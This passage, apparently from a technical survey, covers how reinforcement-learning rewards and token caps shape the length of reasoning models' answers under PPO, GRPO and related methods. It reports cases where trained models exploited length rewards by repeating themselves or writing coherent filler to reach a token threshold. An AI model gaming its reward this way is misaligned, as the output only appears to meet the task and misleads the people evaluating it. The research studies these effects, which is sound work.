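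To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it had never solved, even with extensive sampling. Every attempt received a reward of −0.5, and responses grew longer as the loss fell. The extra tokens never produced a correct answer, so the responses cannot have grown because longer reasoning helped the model solve the problems.

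The theory behind this result overlaps with that of Liu and colleagues. The preference for long wrong answers appears only when the loss averages over tokens; if it summed them, the total would be about −10 at any length. A lower loss on long answers also does not by itself show that the gradient leads toward them. A more direct explanation is that most of the penalty falls near the end of the answer. The last token gets the full −0.5, and a token 100 places earlier gets −0.003, so training mainly discourages ending the answer there. Fatemi and colleagues prove a related result for GRPO, showing that when a rollout has a negative advantage, making its end-of-answer token less likely lowers the loss.

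On unsolvable problems, however, GRPO shortened responses to fewer than 80 tokens. All rollouts in a group received the same reward, so only the KL term, a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, still influenced training. Negative rewards can therefore explain longer responses in PPO, but in GRPO they can do so only when a group also contains some correct rollouts.

Under both PPO and GRPO, answers to problems that the model sometimes solved became shorter as accuracy improved. Fatemi and colleagues used this to shorten the answers of models that already reasoned at length. After PPO on eight MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer length on four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The gain came from a science and engineering test, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%. Accuracy fell by 1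 to 3 points on all three mathematics tests. Most of the removed text was unnecessary, but some of it may have been useful.

Fatemi and colleagues recommend keeping λ below 1 for stability. But in DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO with λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, and raising λ to 1 nearly closed the gap.

### What makes length grow steadily

Yeo and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments on controlling length during training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, then trained them with PPO on 7,500 MATH problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the context window was 16,000 tokens.

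Under a plain outcome reward, both models wrote longer and longer answers until many exceeded the context window. Training accuracy then fell, at some points to near zero. The share of answers over the limit leveled off below 100% because unfinished answers received no reward, which limited further growth. Length fluctuated more in Llama, the weaker of the two models.

Their remedy, the cosine reward, makes the score depend on length as well as correctness. For an answer of L tokens,

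reward = r_end + ½(r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))

where r_start is the reward at zero length and r_end the reward at the maximum length, L_max. Correct and incorrect answers have separate start and end values, and an answer that reaches the maximum gets a fixed penalty instead.

For example, the reward for a correct answer might fall from 2 to 1 over 16,000 tokens while the reward for an incorrect one rises from −1 to 0. A correct answer then earns 1.85 at 4,000 tokens and 1.15 at 12,000, while an incorrect one earns −0.85 and −0.15 at those lengths. A correct answer always earns more than an incorrect one, but the model also gains by stopping early when it is right and by continuing when it would otherwise be wrong.

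This reward stabilized both length and training accuracy for Llama, and improved its test results. But length grew sharply when the settings gave longer correct answers more reward than shorter ones. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to incorrect ones also lengthened the reasoning. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, since the model has to be more confident before giving an answer is worthwhile.

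With enough training, the model began repeating itself on hard questions, which was an easier way to earn the reward for long wrong answers. On those questions it also used "alternatively", a rough sign of trying another approach, less often. A penalty on repeated phrases reduced the repetition, shortened the reasoning and raised test scores. With the same number of training samples, a context window of 8,000 tokens gave better results than one of 4,000 or 16,000, possibly because a model needs more training to make use of a longer window.

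### A task on which the reasoning shrank

In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied outcome rewards to judgments with no mathematical answer. They used Netflix data to train models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a user's query violated sensitivity guidelines. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer matched a human label. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and averages the two results. A perfect score is 1.

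Outcome training usually hurt Qwen2.5-7B. Under GRPO, its score on query sensitivity fell from 0.805 to 0.749, and its scores also fell on two other tasks but rose on the fourth. Mistral-7B improved on all four, for example from 0.724 to 0.765 on query sensitivity. Average response length dropped sharply after about 70 updates. Dong and colleagues describe it as heading toward zero, but the Qwen model they evaluated still wrote about 170 tokens on query sensitivity, down from about 300. They chose each checkpoint by its validation score, so these figures may not include the most extreme drop.

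Their explanation is that guessing a yes-or-no label earned as much reward as reasoning about it, so training favored guessing, which was quicker. The query sensitivity results fit this explanation, since Qwen's score after training almost equals the 0.748 it got before training when prompted to answer without reasoning. The explanation fits less well on a task about the sensitivity of generated responses. Before training, Qwen scored 0.561 on that task without reasoning and 0.520 with it, so dropping the reasoning should have raised its score, but training lowered the score to 0.493.

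Dr. GRPO reached only 0.758 on query sensitivity, so the division by length was not the main problem. Dong and colleagues suspect that Qwen's heavy mathematical training had made its reasoning too rigid for subjective judgments. Comparing two models from different families cannot establish this, because the models differ in many other ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar decline on audio questions, where plain GRPO shortened responses to almost nothing.

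The attempted repairs test the effect of length itself unusually cleanly. An unlimited bonus for length produced repetitive nonsense up to the 8,192-token cap and a score of 0.210. A penalty for falling short of 1,000 tokens, applied to right and wrong answers alike, produced about 990 tokens of coherent filler and a score of 0.760. A bonus given only for correct answers below 1,000 tokens produced about 980 tokens and a score of 0.851. The last two models wrote almost the same amount, but their scores differed by 0.091.

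### When added length is evidence of better reasoning

A rise in average length is hard to interpret unless it is split by correctness. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model stayed below about 4,000 tokens during training, while incorrect ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the cap. This was a single run, and its reward penalized length only in correct answers. Most of the growth was in incorrect answers, so it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

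A drop in a trained model's score under a shorter token limit does not show that the problems required long reasoning. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 averaged 54.7% on five mathematics benchmarks with 8,000 tokens and 28.5% with 3,000, because it needed the longer limit to finish its answers. But a model trained with Dr. GRPO from the same Qwen base averaged 51.4% within 3,000 tokens. The first model had learned to write long answers, though most of the problems it solved may not have required them.

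Stronger evidence that the added length helps would be that correct answers to the same problems grow longer under a loss that does not divide by length, and that accuracy falls when the model is retrained to omit the added steps. R1-Zero meets part of this standard. Its correct answers grew much longer, and its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the length cap, which suggests that the extra room helped at least some attempts. DeepSeek did not publish a matching run without the growth in length, so nobody can tell how much of the accuracy gain depended on it.

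## A hard cap on generated tokens

A completion cap is a rule of the training environment. Tokens cost nothing up to the limit. At the limit, the software stops the rollout, and the verifier scores whatever answer it finds, which is usually none. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, define the reward for a rollout under a cap of L tokens as

reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct answer, otherwise 0

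With a cap of 8,000 tokens, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 whether it ends at token 2,000 or token 7,990, while a solution that needed 8,010 tokens receives 0. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) treats truncation as a special case of a length reward, with a single drop at the limit. A per-token penalty instead lowers the reward with every extra token.

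The cap applies to rollouts during training, and the trained model can exceed it afterwards. Hou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a 4,000-token cap and also stated the limit in the prompt. When they tested it on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32,768 tokens, its responses averaged 8,301 tokens, down from 15,484 before training.

### How a cap shortens reasoning

Rollouts of the same problem vary in length, so any pattern of reasoning that adds tokens raises the chance of reaching the cap. Suppose lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, and the cap is 8,000. If the average is 6,000 tokens, 16% of rollouts reach the cap, compared with only 2% if the average is 4,000. Training therefore favors shorter reasoning, although the reward contains no term for length. As the average falls below 4,000, the pressure to shorten fades because almost no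 rollouts reach the cap.

The same pressure can remove useful reasoning. Suppose a 500-token check raises the accuracy of finished answers from 80% to 90%. If a model averages 6,000 tokens without the check, adding it raises the share of rollouts that finish with a correct answer from 67% to 70%. If the model averages 7,000, the share falls from 55% to 54% because the additional rollouts that hit the cap outweigh the gain in accuracy, so training would discourage the check.

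Some researchers set a low cap only to save computation, but the cap still affects what the model learns. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens for this reason. About a tenth of responses exceeded this limit early in training, and the paper warns of an implicit selection pressure against long responses.

A cap also makes training curves harder to interpret. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first training stage in which accuracy on finished responses began to improve only after step 100. Until then, the model could still raise its overall score by finishing more responses within the cap.

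### When every rollout runs out

When every rollout in a group reaches the cap without an answer, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the group doesn't train the model toward either correct or shorter answers. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this reward starvation in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*.

A tight cap can leave training with little signal even on problems the model can solve. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time with enough tokens, but only one in 20 of those solutions fits under the cap. Its success rate in training is then 3%, and 61% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct answer and so give no signal. Without the cap, fewer than one group in 1,000 would give no signal.

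Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 4,000-token cap. At the start of training, for nearly half the problems, all 16 rollouts scored zero, mainly because they were too long. The updates therefore came mostly from problems the model could already solve within the cap.

### Three ways to treat an unfinished rollout

The simplest rule gives an unfinished rollout the same score as a wrong answer. Another rule, called overlong filtering, leaves it out of the update. *DAPO* also introduced a graded penalty that begins before the cap. Its cap is 20,480 tokens, and the last 4,096 form a buffer in which

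penalty = (16,384 − length) / 4,096

The penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens, −0.5 at 18,432 and −1 at 20,480. *DAPO* adds it to a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, a wrong one of the same length scores −1.5, and an unfinished rollout scores −2. Correct answers within the cap score at least 0 and wrong ones at most −1, so a long correct answer always scores higher than a short wrong one.

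The table shows the GRPO advantages that each rule would give to the same four rollouts.

| Rollout | Scored as wrong | Left out | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.15 |
| Correct, 18,432 tokens | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Wrong, 12,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1.41 | −0.52 |
| Unfinished at 20,480 tokens | −1.00 | None | −1.36 |

Scoring unfinished rollouts as wrong encourages the model to finish before the limit, even by guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and cannot score lower than no answer. The rule also penalizes sound reasoning that needed more tokens to finish. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) describes such rollouts as falsely labeled negatives, which are most common early in training.

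Leaving out unfinished rollouts removes this noise, but it also removes the penalty for rambling. On a problem that the model is likely to get wrong, a finished answer usually gets a negative advantage and an unfinished one gets none, so running out of tokens becomes the safer outcome. The strength of this incentive depends on how the software computes the group mean. In the table, the mean also excludes the unfinished rollout, so the remaining advantages sum to zero. If the software instead counts the rollout as a zero in the mean before dropping it, the other three keep advantages of 1, 1 and −1, which have a positive sum, so the update still favors finishing.

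The graded penalty encourages the model to stop before the limit and gives a long correct answer a lower reward than a short one. But it penalizes a rollout that is close to a solution as much as one of the same length that is repeating itself.

Results conflict on which rule is best. In *DAPO*, leaving out unfinished rollouts raised plain GRPO's AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%, and adding the graded penalty after one further change raised it from 38% to 41%. But *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that leaving them out brought no benefit and increased the share of overlong rollouts. Returning to a negative reward taught the model to repeat itself less.

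*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares the rules at several caps, which helps reconcile some of these results. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, leaving out unfinished rollouts stabilized training and improved performance. With a cap of 32,000, penalizing them worked better, particularly on coding tests, and also produced shorter answers. The penalty discourages much good reasoning along with the bad when many rollouts run out of tokens, but less when only a few do, because those few are more likely to be rambling.

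### Raising the cap in stages

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) made this rule change part of their training. After supervised fine-tuning and other reinforcement learning, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics in three stages of 100 to 200 updates each.

| Cap | Purpose | Share unfinished | Unfinished rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | Compress overlong reasoning | 30–50% at first, then about 15% | Left out |
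| 32,000 | Stabilize length | 5–10% at first | Scored 0 |
| 40,000 | Extend reasoning on hard problems | Not stated | Not stated |

After supervised fine-tuning, small and medium-sized models wrote so much that 15–20% of their AIME attempts were still incomplete at 32,000 tokens. The first stage addressed this by using a lower cap. This brought different starting models to a similar average length, about 16,000 tokens, so the later stages needed little adjustment for each model.

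Wang and colleagues left out unfinished rollouts in this stage because scoring them as 0 would penalize long reasoning on difficult problems too heavily. With up to half of the rollouts unfinished, they expected those zeros to make rewards noisy, destabilize training and sharply reduce accuracy. In the second stage, far fewer rollouts hit the token limit, so they scored these as 0 to make the model keep its reasoning within that limit.

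The share of unfinished rollouts fell during the first stage even though they were not penalized. In *rStar2-Agent*, leaving out unfinished rollouts raised that share. The difference may be due to how each system computes the group mean, but the tasks and models also differ.

After the second stage, accuracy on the easy and medium AIME problems had nearly leveled off, at 99% and 85%, while accuracy on the hard ones remained below 30%. The models also did not fully use the 64,000 tokens allowed in testing. The next stage raised the training cap from 32,000 to 40,000 tokens, and accuracy on the hard problems rose from 30% to 40%. The higher cap probably helped, but this stage also added training, and Wang and colleagues do not describe a control run that kept the cap at 32,000.

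The whole mathematics phase raised the AIME 2025 score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 75.2% to 81.9%. A 14-billion-parameter model started with higher accuracy, so Wang and colleagues skipped the strictest stage to avoid an early drop. They set the first cap at 28,000 tokens and then raised it directly to 40,000.

Staging also affects which problems are worth keeping. After each pass through the data, the software removed problems the model had always or never solved. It then put back 10% of the unsolved ones, in case the model could solve them after later updates.

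### Lowering the cap in stages

Hou and colleagues instead lowered the cap in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, to shorten the answers of models that already reasoned at length. At the end of each stage, they identified the checkpoints that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy on earlier AIME problems and continued from the one with the shortest answers.

This gradual approach should reduce the risk of starvation. A model that averages 10,000 tokens will seldom finish within 2,000, but it may do so after learning to finish within 4,000. The table compares the gradual approach with training under a 2,000-token cap from the start. Each cell shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests and average length in tokens.

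| Starting model | Before training | 2,000 from the start | 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 | 56.9%, 4,650 | 57.4%, 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 | 61.7%, 3,429 | 63.2%, 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 | 82.7%, 4,824 | 82.4%, 4,494 |

The first model had learned to reason only by imitating the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Its answers became nearly two-thirds shorter with no loss of accuracy. The other two had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and both lost some accuracy. Training in stages helped the two small models but not the 32-billion-parameter one, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped sharply once its answers fell below a certain length. The comparison somewhat favors the staged runs because they include additional rounds of training.

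Hou and colleagues examined what the first model had stopped writing. Per 1,000 tokens, phrases expressing hesitation and self-correction became much rarer, verification phrases slightly rarer, and computation phrases slightly more common. Most of the lost text was therefore probably dispensable, but the cap also removed some checking.

### Whether plain truncation is enough

Plain truncation tends to reduce accuracy, so many researchers have designed more elaborate length rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that the optimization causes this drop. They fixed three problems in the optimization and kept the simplest rule, which gives zero reward to any response over 4,000 tokens.

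The first repair changes the scaling of advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, so a single correct rollout out of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87. Under a tight cap, that rollout may have differed from the others only because it happened to fit within the limit. Liu and colleagues still subtract the group mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which is less sensitive to a single group. With plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 declined throughout training. With the new scaling, it began to recover after about 100 updates and ended about 3 points higher at a similar length.

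The second repair is *DAPO*'s looser clipping, which keeps the model from settling too early on a narrow set of responses. The third is dynamic sampling, which replaces problems whose rollouts all score 0 or all score 1. Without it, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the cap, whereas with it they shortened quickly and then grew again to use the available tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute the excessive shortening to easy problems, which made up nearly 40% of the batch later in training. The effect is probably indirect, since groups with equal rewards only reduce the number of problems that determine the update.

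With all three repairs, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response length on five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five. On AIME 2024, its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 55.6% while its token use fell from 13,241 to 3,230. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 29.8% to 34.4% on the same test.

Liu and colleagues then combined the repaired optimization with several more complex length rewards. These balanced accuracy and length differently, but none was clearly better than truncation on both. Training with truncation also took less compute because rollouts stopped at the cap, whereas the other rewards required generating each response in full before scoring its length.

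The result does not hold for every model. Under a 6,000-token cap, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024, although it improved slightly on three other tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to public training data that was too easy for such a capable model. They recovered the lost accuracy by taking the largest quarter of the weight changes from training, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7%, and its output was still 46% shorter than the original's across the five tests.

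A tight cap hurt performance more in *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model for robots. Li and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned model under caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and compared the checkpoints after 40 updates. The 4,000-token cap substantially reduced performance on complex reasoning. They adopted the 16,000-token cap, which gave the best performance with only moderately longer answers.

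All three runs also rewarded correct answers for using fewer tokens, so they did not test the cap alone. The results also do not contradict Liu and colleagues, because Li and colleagues used GRPO and do not mention the same repairs. Together, the two studies suggest that a cap of 4,000 tokens can be enough for some mathematics models with careful optimization, but is a risky default for a broader mix of tasks.

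### Several problems under one cap

Dynamic sampling discards starved groups after the model has generated them. Concurrent Constraint Reinforcement (CCR), which Yang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is meant to produce fewer of these groups. Each prompt contains three problems, and the model works through them in order within a shared cap of 8,000 tokens. The verifier checks each answer separately, so a correct answer to the first problem still counts if the rollout reaches the cap during the second.

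The accuracy reward is the number of correct answers divided by three. Unfinished problems stay in the denominator, so the model cannot raise its score by skipping hard ones. The full reward is twice the accuracy reward plus a smaller reward for the required format. In Yang and colleagues' example, all four rollouts run out of tokens before finishing the three problems.

| Rollout | Correct answers | Accuracy reward | Reward minus group mean |
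|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

Under the ordinary rule, four unfinished rollouts would all score zero. Here the third gets a push upward and the first a push downward. A group is informative whenever its rollouts do not all have the same number of correct answers. If a group has S independent rollouts of N problems, and p_c is the chance that a rollout gets exactly c answers right, then

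chance of an informative group = 1 − (p₀^S + p₁^S + … + p_N^S)

Suppose a prompt has three problems, and each rollout has a 50% chance of getting none right, a 30% chance of getting one, a 20% chance of getting two, and no chance of getting all three. With four rollouts, the chance that their accuracy rewards differ is 1 − (0.5⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.2⁴), or about 93%. If the cap is too short for any rollout to finish even the first problem, they all get no correct answers and the chance is zero, however many problems share the prompt. The chance is also zero if every rollout gets exactly one answer right. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the share of groups whose accuracy rewards differ, since neither the average reward nor the truncation rate shows it.

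The shared cap also means that reasoning that helps with one problem can lower the overall reward if it leaves too few tokens to answer another. Suppose extra reasoning on the first problem raises its chance of success by 10 percentage points. If all three answers still fit, the expected accuracy reward rises by 0.10/3, or about 0.03. If the extra tokens leave no room for the third answer, which had a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward changes by (0.10 − 0.60)/3, or about −0.17.

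CCR works only if the software keeps unfinished rollouts in the update, because overlong filtering would discard the answers the method is meant to credit. The order of the problems also matters, since a long first solution can use up the tokens needed for the other two. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so an unfinished and possibly useless last attempt gets the same credit as the correct answers before it.

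The shared cap comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to shorten answers. During training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to solve three problems at a time within 5,120 tokens, and a 4-billion-parameter model had to solve three within 8,000. When tested on one problem at a time, the smaller model used 40% to 63% fewer tokens, and the larger one used 16% to 32% fewer.

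The larger model's accuracy rose on all five tests. The smaller model's accuracy rose on three but fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025 and from 91.4% to 87.6% on a set of 500 MATH problems. For the smaller model, a cap of 4,096 tokens hurt accuracy, and a cap of 6,144 saved fewer tokens. Replacing the shared cap with a flat penalty per token made accuracy collapse at both weightings tested.

The October paper compares CCR with ordinary GRPO on single problems under a 32,000-token cap. CCR reduced the tokens per training update by 82.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 975,464 to 174,957, and by 79.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 793,832 to 165,788. The comparison changes both the cap and the number of problems per prompt, so it does not show how much of the reduction requires CCR and how much any 8,000-token cap would have achieved.

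Over 1,000 updates, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy reward still rose from 0.142 to 0.509, while its average rollout for three problems shortened from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens. Part of the reward increase may come from the model finishing more problems rather than reasoning better. On nine mathematics tests with one problem per prompt, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.7% for this model and from 75.3% to 77.7% for the smaller one, and both models' responses became about a quarter shorter.

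Those gains are relative to the models before training, not to models trained with the 32,000-token baseline. Yang and colleagues also did not measure how many tokens each method needs to reach the same accuracy. CCR would use fewer total tokens if it needed less than 5.6 times as many updates as the baseline for the smaller model, or less than 4.8 times as many for the larger one.

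## Penalties for length inside the reward

Unlike a completion cap, a length penalty lowers the reward as the rollout grows, so training has to weigh accuracy against length. The simplest version is

reward = c − λ × length

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty per token.

### An exchange rate between accuracy and tokens

The number λ sets how much accuracy a token is worth. At λ = 0.00002, saving 5,000 tokens adds 0.10 to the reward, as much as a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time in 9,000 tokens has an expected reward of 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62, the same as a model that solves it 70% of the time in 4,000 tokens. A 500-token check lowers the reward by 0.01, so it is worth making if it raises accuracy by more than one percentage point.

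The same rate can make it pointless to attempt a hard problem. If the model needs 8,000 tokens and succeeds 10% of the time, its expected reward is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06. A wrong answer given immediately scores about 0, so training favors giving up. *PACE* (2026) derives an upper bound on λ of 1/L, where L is the number of tokens in the shortest correct solution. Above that bound, failing immediately scores higher than solving the problem. The bound assumes that spending L tokens always produces a correct answer. If the probability of success is p, the bound falls to p/L, which is 0.0000125 in this example. At that rate, halving an easy 1,000-token solution gains only 0.006. *PACE* concludes that any single rate is either too high for hard problems or too low for easy ones.

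### How the main designs differ

A flat penalty applies one rate to every rollout, right or wrong. *Kimi k1.5* instead scores each rollout's length against the other rollouts of the same problem:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct rollout receives this score, which runs from 0.5 down to −0.5. An incorrect one receives it only when it is negative, so a short wrong answer gets no bonus but a long one loses reward. The software multiplies the score by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward. With a weight of 0.2, each extra token lowers a correct rollout's reward by 0.00005 when the longest and shortest rollouts in the group differ by 4,000 tokens, and by 0.002 when they differ by 100. The penalty slowed early training, so the Kimi team trained without it at first and added it later.

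Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalize only correct answers:

reward = c × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation))

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct rollouts of the same problem, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Because α is below 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. For lengths near the mean, each extra token lowers the reward by about α divided by four times the standard deviation. With α = 0.2, that is 0.000025 if the standard deviation is 2,000 tokens and 0.0001 if it is 500.

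Arora and Zanette prove that the policy with the highest expected reward is fully accurate and gives the shortest correct response to every problem. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that each problem has at least one correct response. Under those assumptions, the best policy could state every answer without reasoning. A real model usually has to reason to find the answer, so shortening its responses may lower its accuracy, a trade-off the theorem doesn't account for.

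Other designs lower the penalty rate on harder problems, measuring difficulty by the share of correct rollouts in a group. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) does this, and *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also considers how much the lengths of the correct answers vary. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies its penalty only in a buffer zone before the length cap. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a correct rollout gets a quarter of the penalty, while an incorrect one always gets the full penalty.

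Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, multiply accuracy by brevity. Their budget b is the median length of the correct rollouts in the group, and a correct rollout of n tokens receives

reward = min(1, cos(πn / 2b) + 0.8) if n is below b, otherwise 0

Wrong answers get 0. If the median is 6,000 tokens, a correct answer gets the full reward up to about 5,230 tokens, just over 0.8 at 5,999, and 0 at 6,000.

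The table applies each design to the same four rollouts. The calculations use λ = 0.00002 for the flat penalty, a weight of 0.2 for *Kimi k1.5*, α = 0.2, and a buffer from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens in which the full penalty rises from 0 to 1.

| Design | Correct, 2,000 tokens | Correct, 6,000 tokens | Wrong, 2,000 tokens | Wrong, 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | 0.96 | 0.88 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
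| *Kimi k1.5* | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| *Apriel-Reasoner* | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the long correct answer scores no better than a wrong one. The rule is harshest on hard problems. When only one rollout in a group is correct, its length is the median, so it scores 0 and the group provides no signal. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and each group has 10 rollouts, 79% of the groups with any correct answer have exactly one.

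A length penalty can also give a correct answer a negative advantage when its reward is well above 0. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three of six rollouts are correct, and the penalty lowers their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The group's mean reward is then 0.255, so GRPO gives the longest correct answer an advantage of −0.17 instead of 1, and training makes that answer less likely. Milder penalties confine this effect to easy problems. If every correct answer scores at least 0.8 and no answer scores more than 1, a correct answer can fall below the mean only if at least 80% of the group is correct.

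Some designs add a bonus for brevity instead of subtracting a penalty. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) argues that the two work about equally well, because only differences within a group matter. It cautions, however, that a large penalty can push the reward for a long correct answer toward zero. *Think Right* (2025) reports that simply favoring shorter rollouts sharply reduced length and accuracy. To address this, it gave a length reward only to correct answers, with a minimum bonus for those longer than the median.

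### Accuracy and tokens in the main experiments

Arora and Zanette used only 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 3,200 mathematics problems to train two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The 7-billion-parameter model used 65% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. On 500 MATH problems it used 37% fewer and lost 2.2 points, and on AIME 2024 it used 16% fewer and lost 3.3. For each percent of tokens saved, the model lost about eight times as much accuracy on AIME as on GSM8K.

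Some of the saving did not come from the penalty, since answers to MATH and AIME problems also became shorter without it (α = 0). Compared with that run, answers at α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME. The largest setting, α = 0.4, shortened answers so quickly that accuracy dropped more than at the other settings.

*Kimi k1.5* reports scores for a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one. The short model scored 60.8% on AIME and 94.6% on MATH, compared with 77.5% and 96.2% for the long model. The developers combined several shortening methods, so the 17-point gap on AIME does not measure the effect of the length reward alone.

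Zheng and colleagues tested their method on the largest models, three versions of Qwen3.5. They trained only on mathematics and averaged the results over five tests of mathematics, code, science and instruction following.

| Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 82.8% | 82.8% | 23,065 | 12,447 |
| 35 billion | 86.2% | 85.5% | 16,863 | 9,698 |
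| 122 billion | 88.2% | 88.1% | 13,880 | 11,187 |

These results depend on stopping training early. For the 9-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 16. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was stable until then and dropped sharply after step 20, while answers kept getting shorter. Zheng and colleagues chose when to stop partly by looking at accuracy curves on two of the five tests, which makes the reported trade-off between accuracy and length look somewhat better than it would on new problems.

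They also replaced the product with a sum, so that long correct answers kept a reward of 1. At the same step, the sum gave an average accuracy of 80.8% and a saving of 42%, compared with 82.8% and 46% for the product. A fixed budget of 12,000 tokens gave 82.1% but saved only 12%, because many rollouts already fit within it. They ran each variant only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

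### Why a tiny penalty can dominate

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can cancel the exchange rate. The following is a calculation made here, not an experimental result. Suppose four rollouts of one problem are all wrong and have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Under a flat penalty, their rewards are −2,000λ, −4,000λ, −6,000λ and −8,000λ. The mean is −5,000λ and the standard deviation is 2,236λ, so the shortest rollout gets

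advantage = (−2,000λ + 5,000λ) / 2,236λ = 1.34

The other three rollouts get advantages of 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Since λ cancels, these advantages are the same however small the penalty is, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. A correct rollout gets an advantage of only 1.00 when half of its group is correct and there is no penalty.

Without the penalty, all four advantages would be 0 and the group would have no effect. In a group that contains both right and wrong answers, a tiny penalty barely changes the advantages, because the difference in correctness accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation. The damage therefore comes from problems the model almost never solves, so a weak base model or a hard training set makes it worse. (Software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which weakens this effect only when the penalty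 is minute.)

Groups in which every answer is correct have the same problem. Arora and Zanette consider rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The standard deviation is then α/√12, and dividing by it gives the shortest answer an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, whatever α is. When they trained with this division, length and accuracy both fell sharply. Their main runs subtracted the average reward of the other rollouts and did not divide by the standard deviation.

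Subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation restores the trade-off between length and correctness set by λ. For the four wrong answers, the largest advantage is then 3,000λ, or 0.06 at λ = 0.00002. *Kimi k1.5* also subtracts a mean without dividing, so its penalty on long wrong answers stays proportional to the penalty's weight. Exempting wrong answers from the penalty removes the problem in groups that are all wrong, but not in groups that are all correct. Dynamic sampling avoids both cases if it discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. If it discards only groups with equal total rewards, it keeps these groups, because the penalty has made their rewards unequal.

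### Collapse under length penalties

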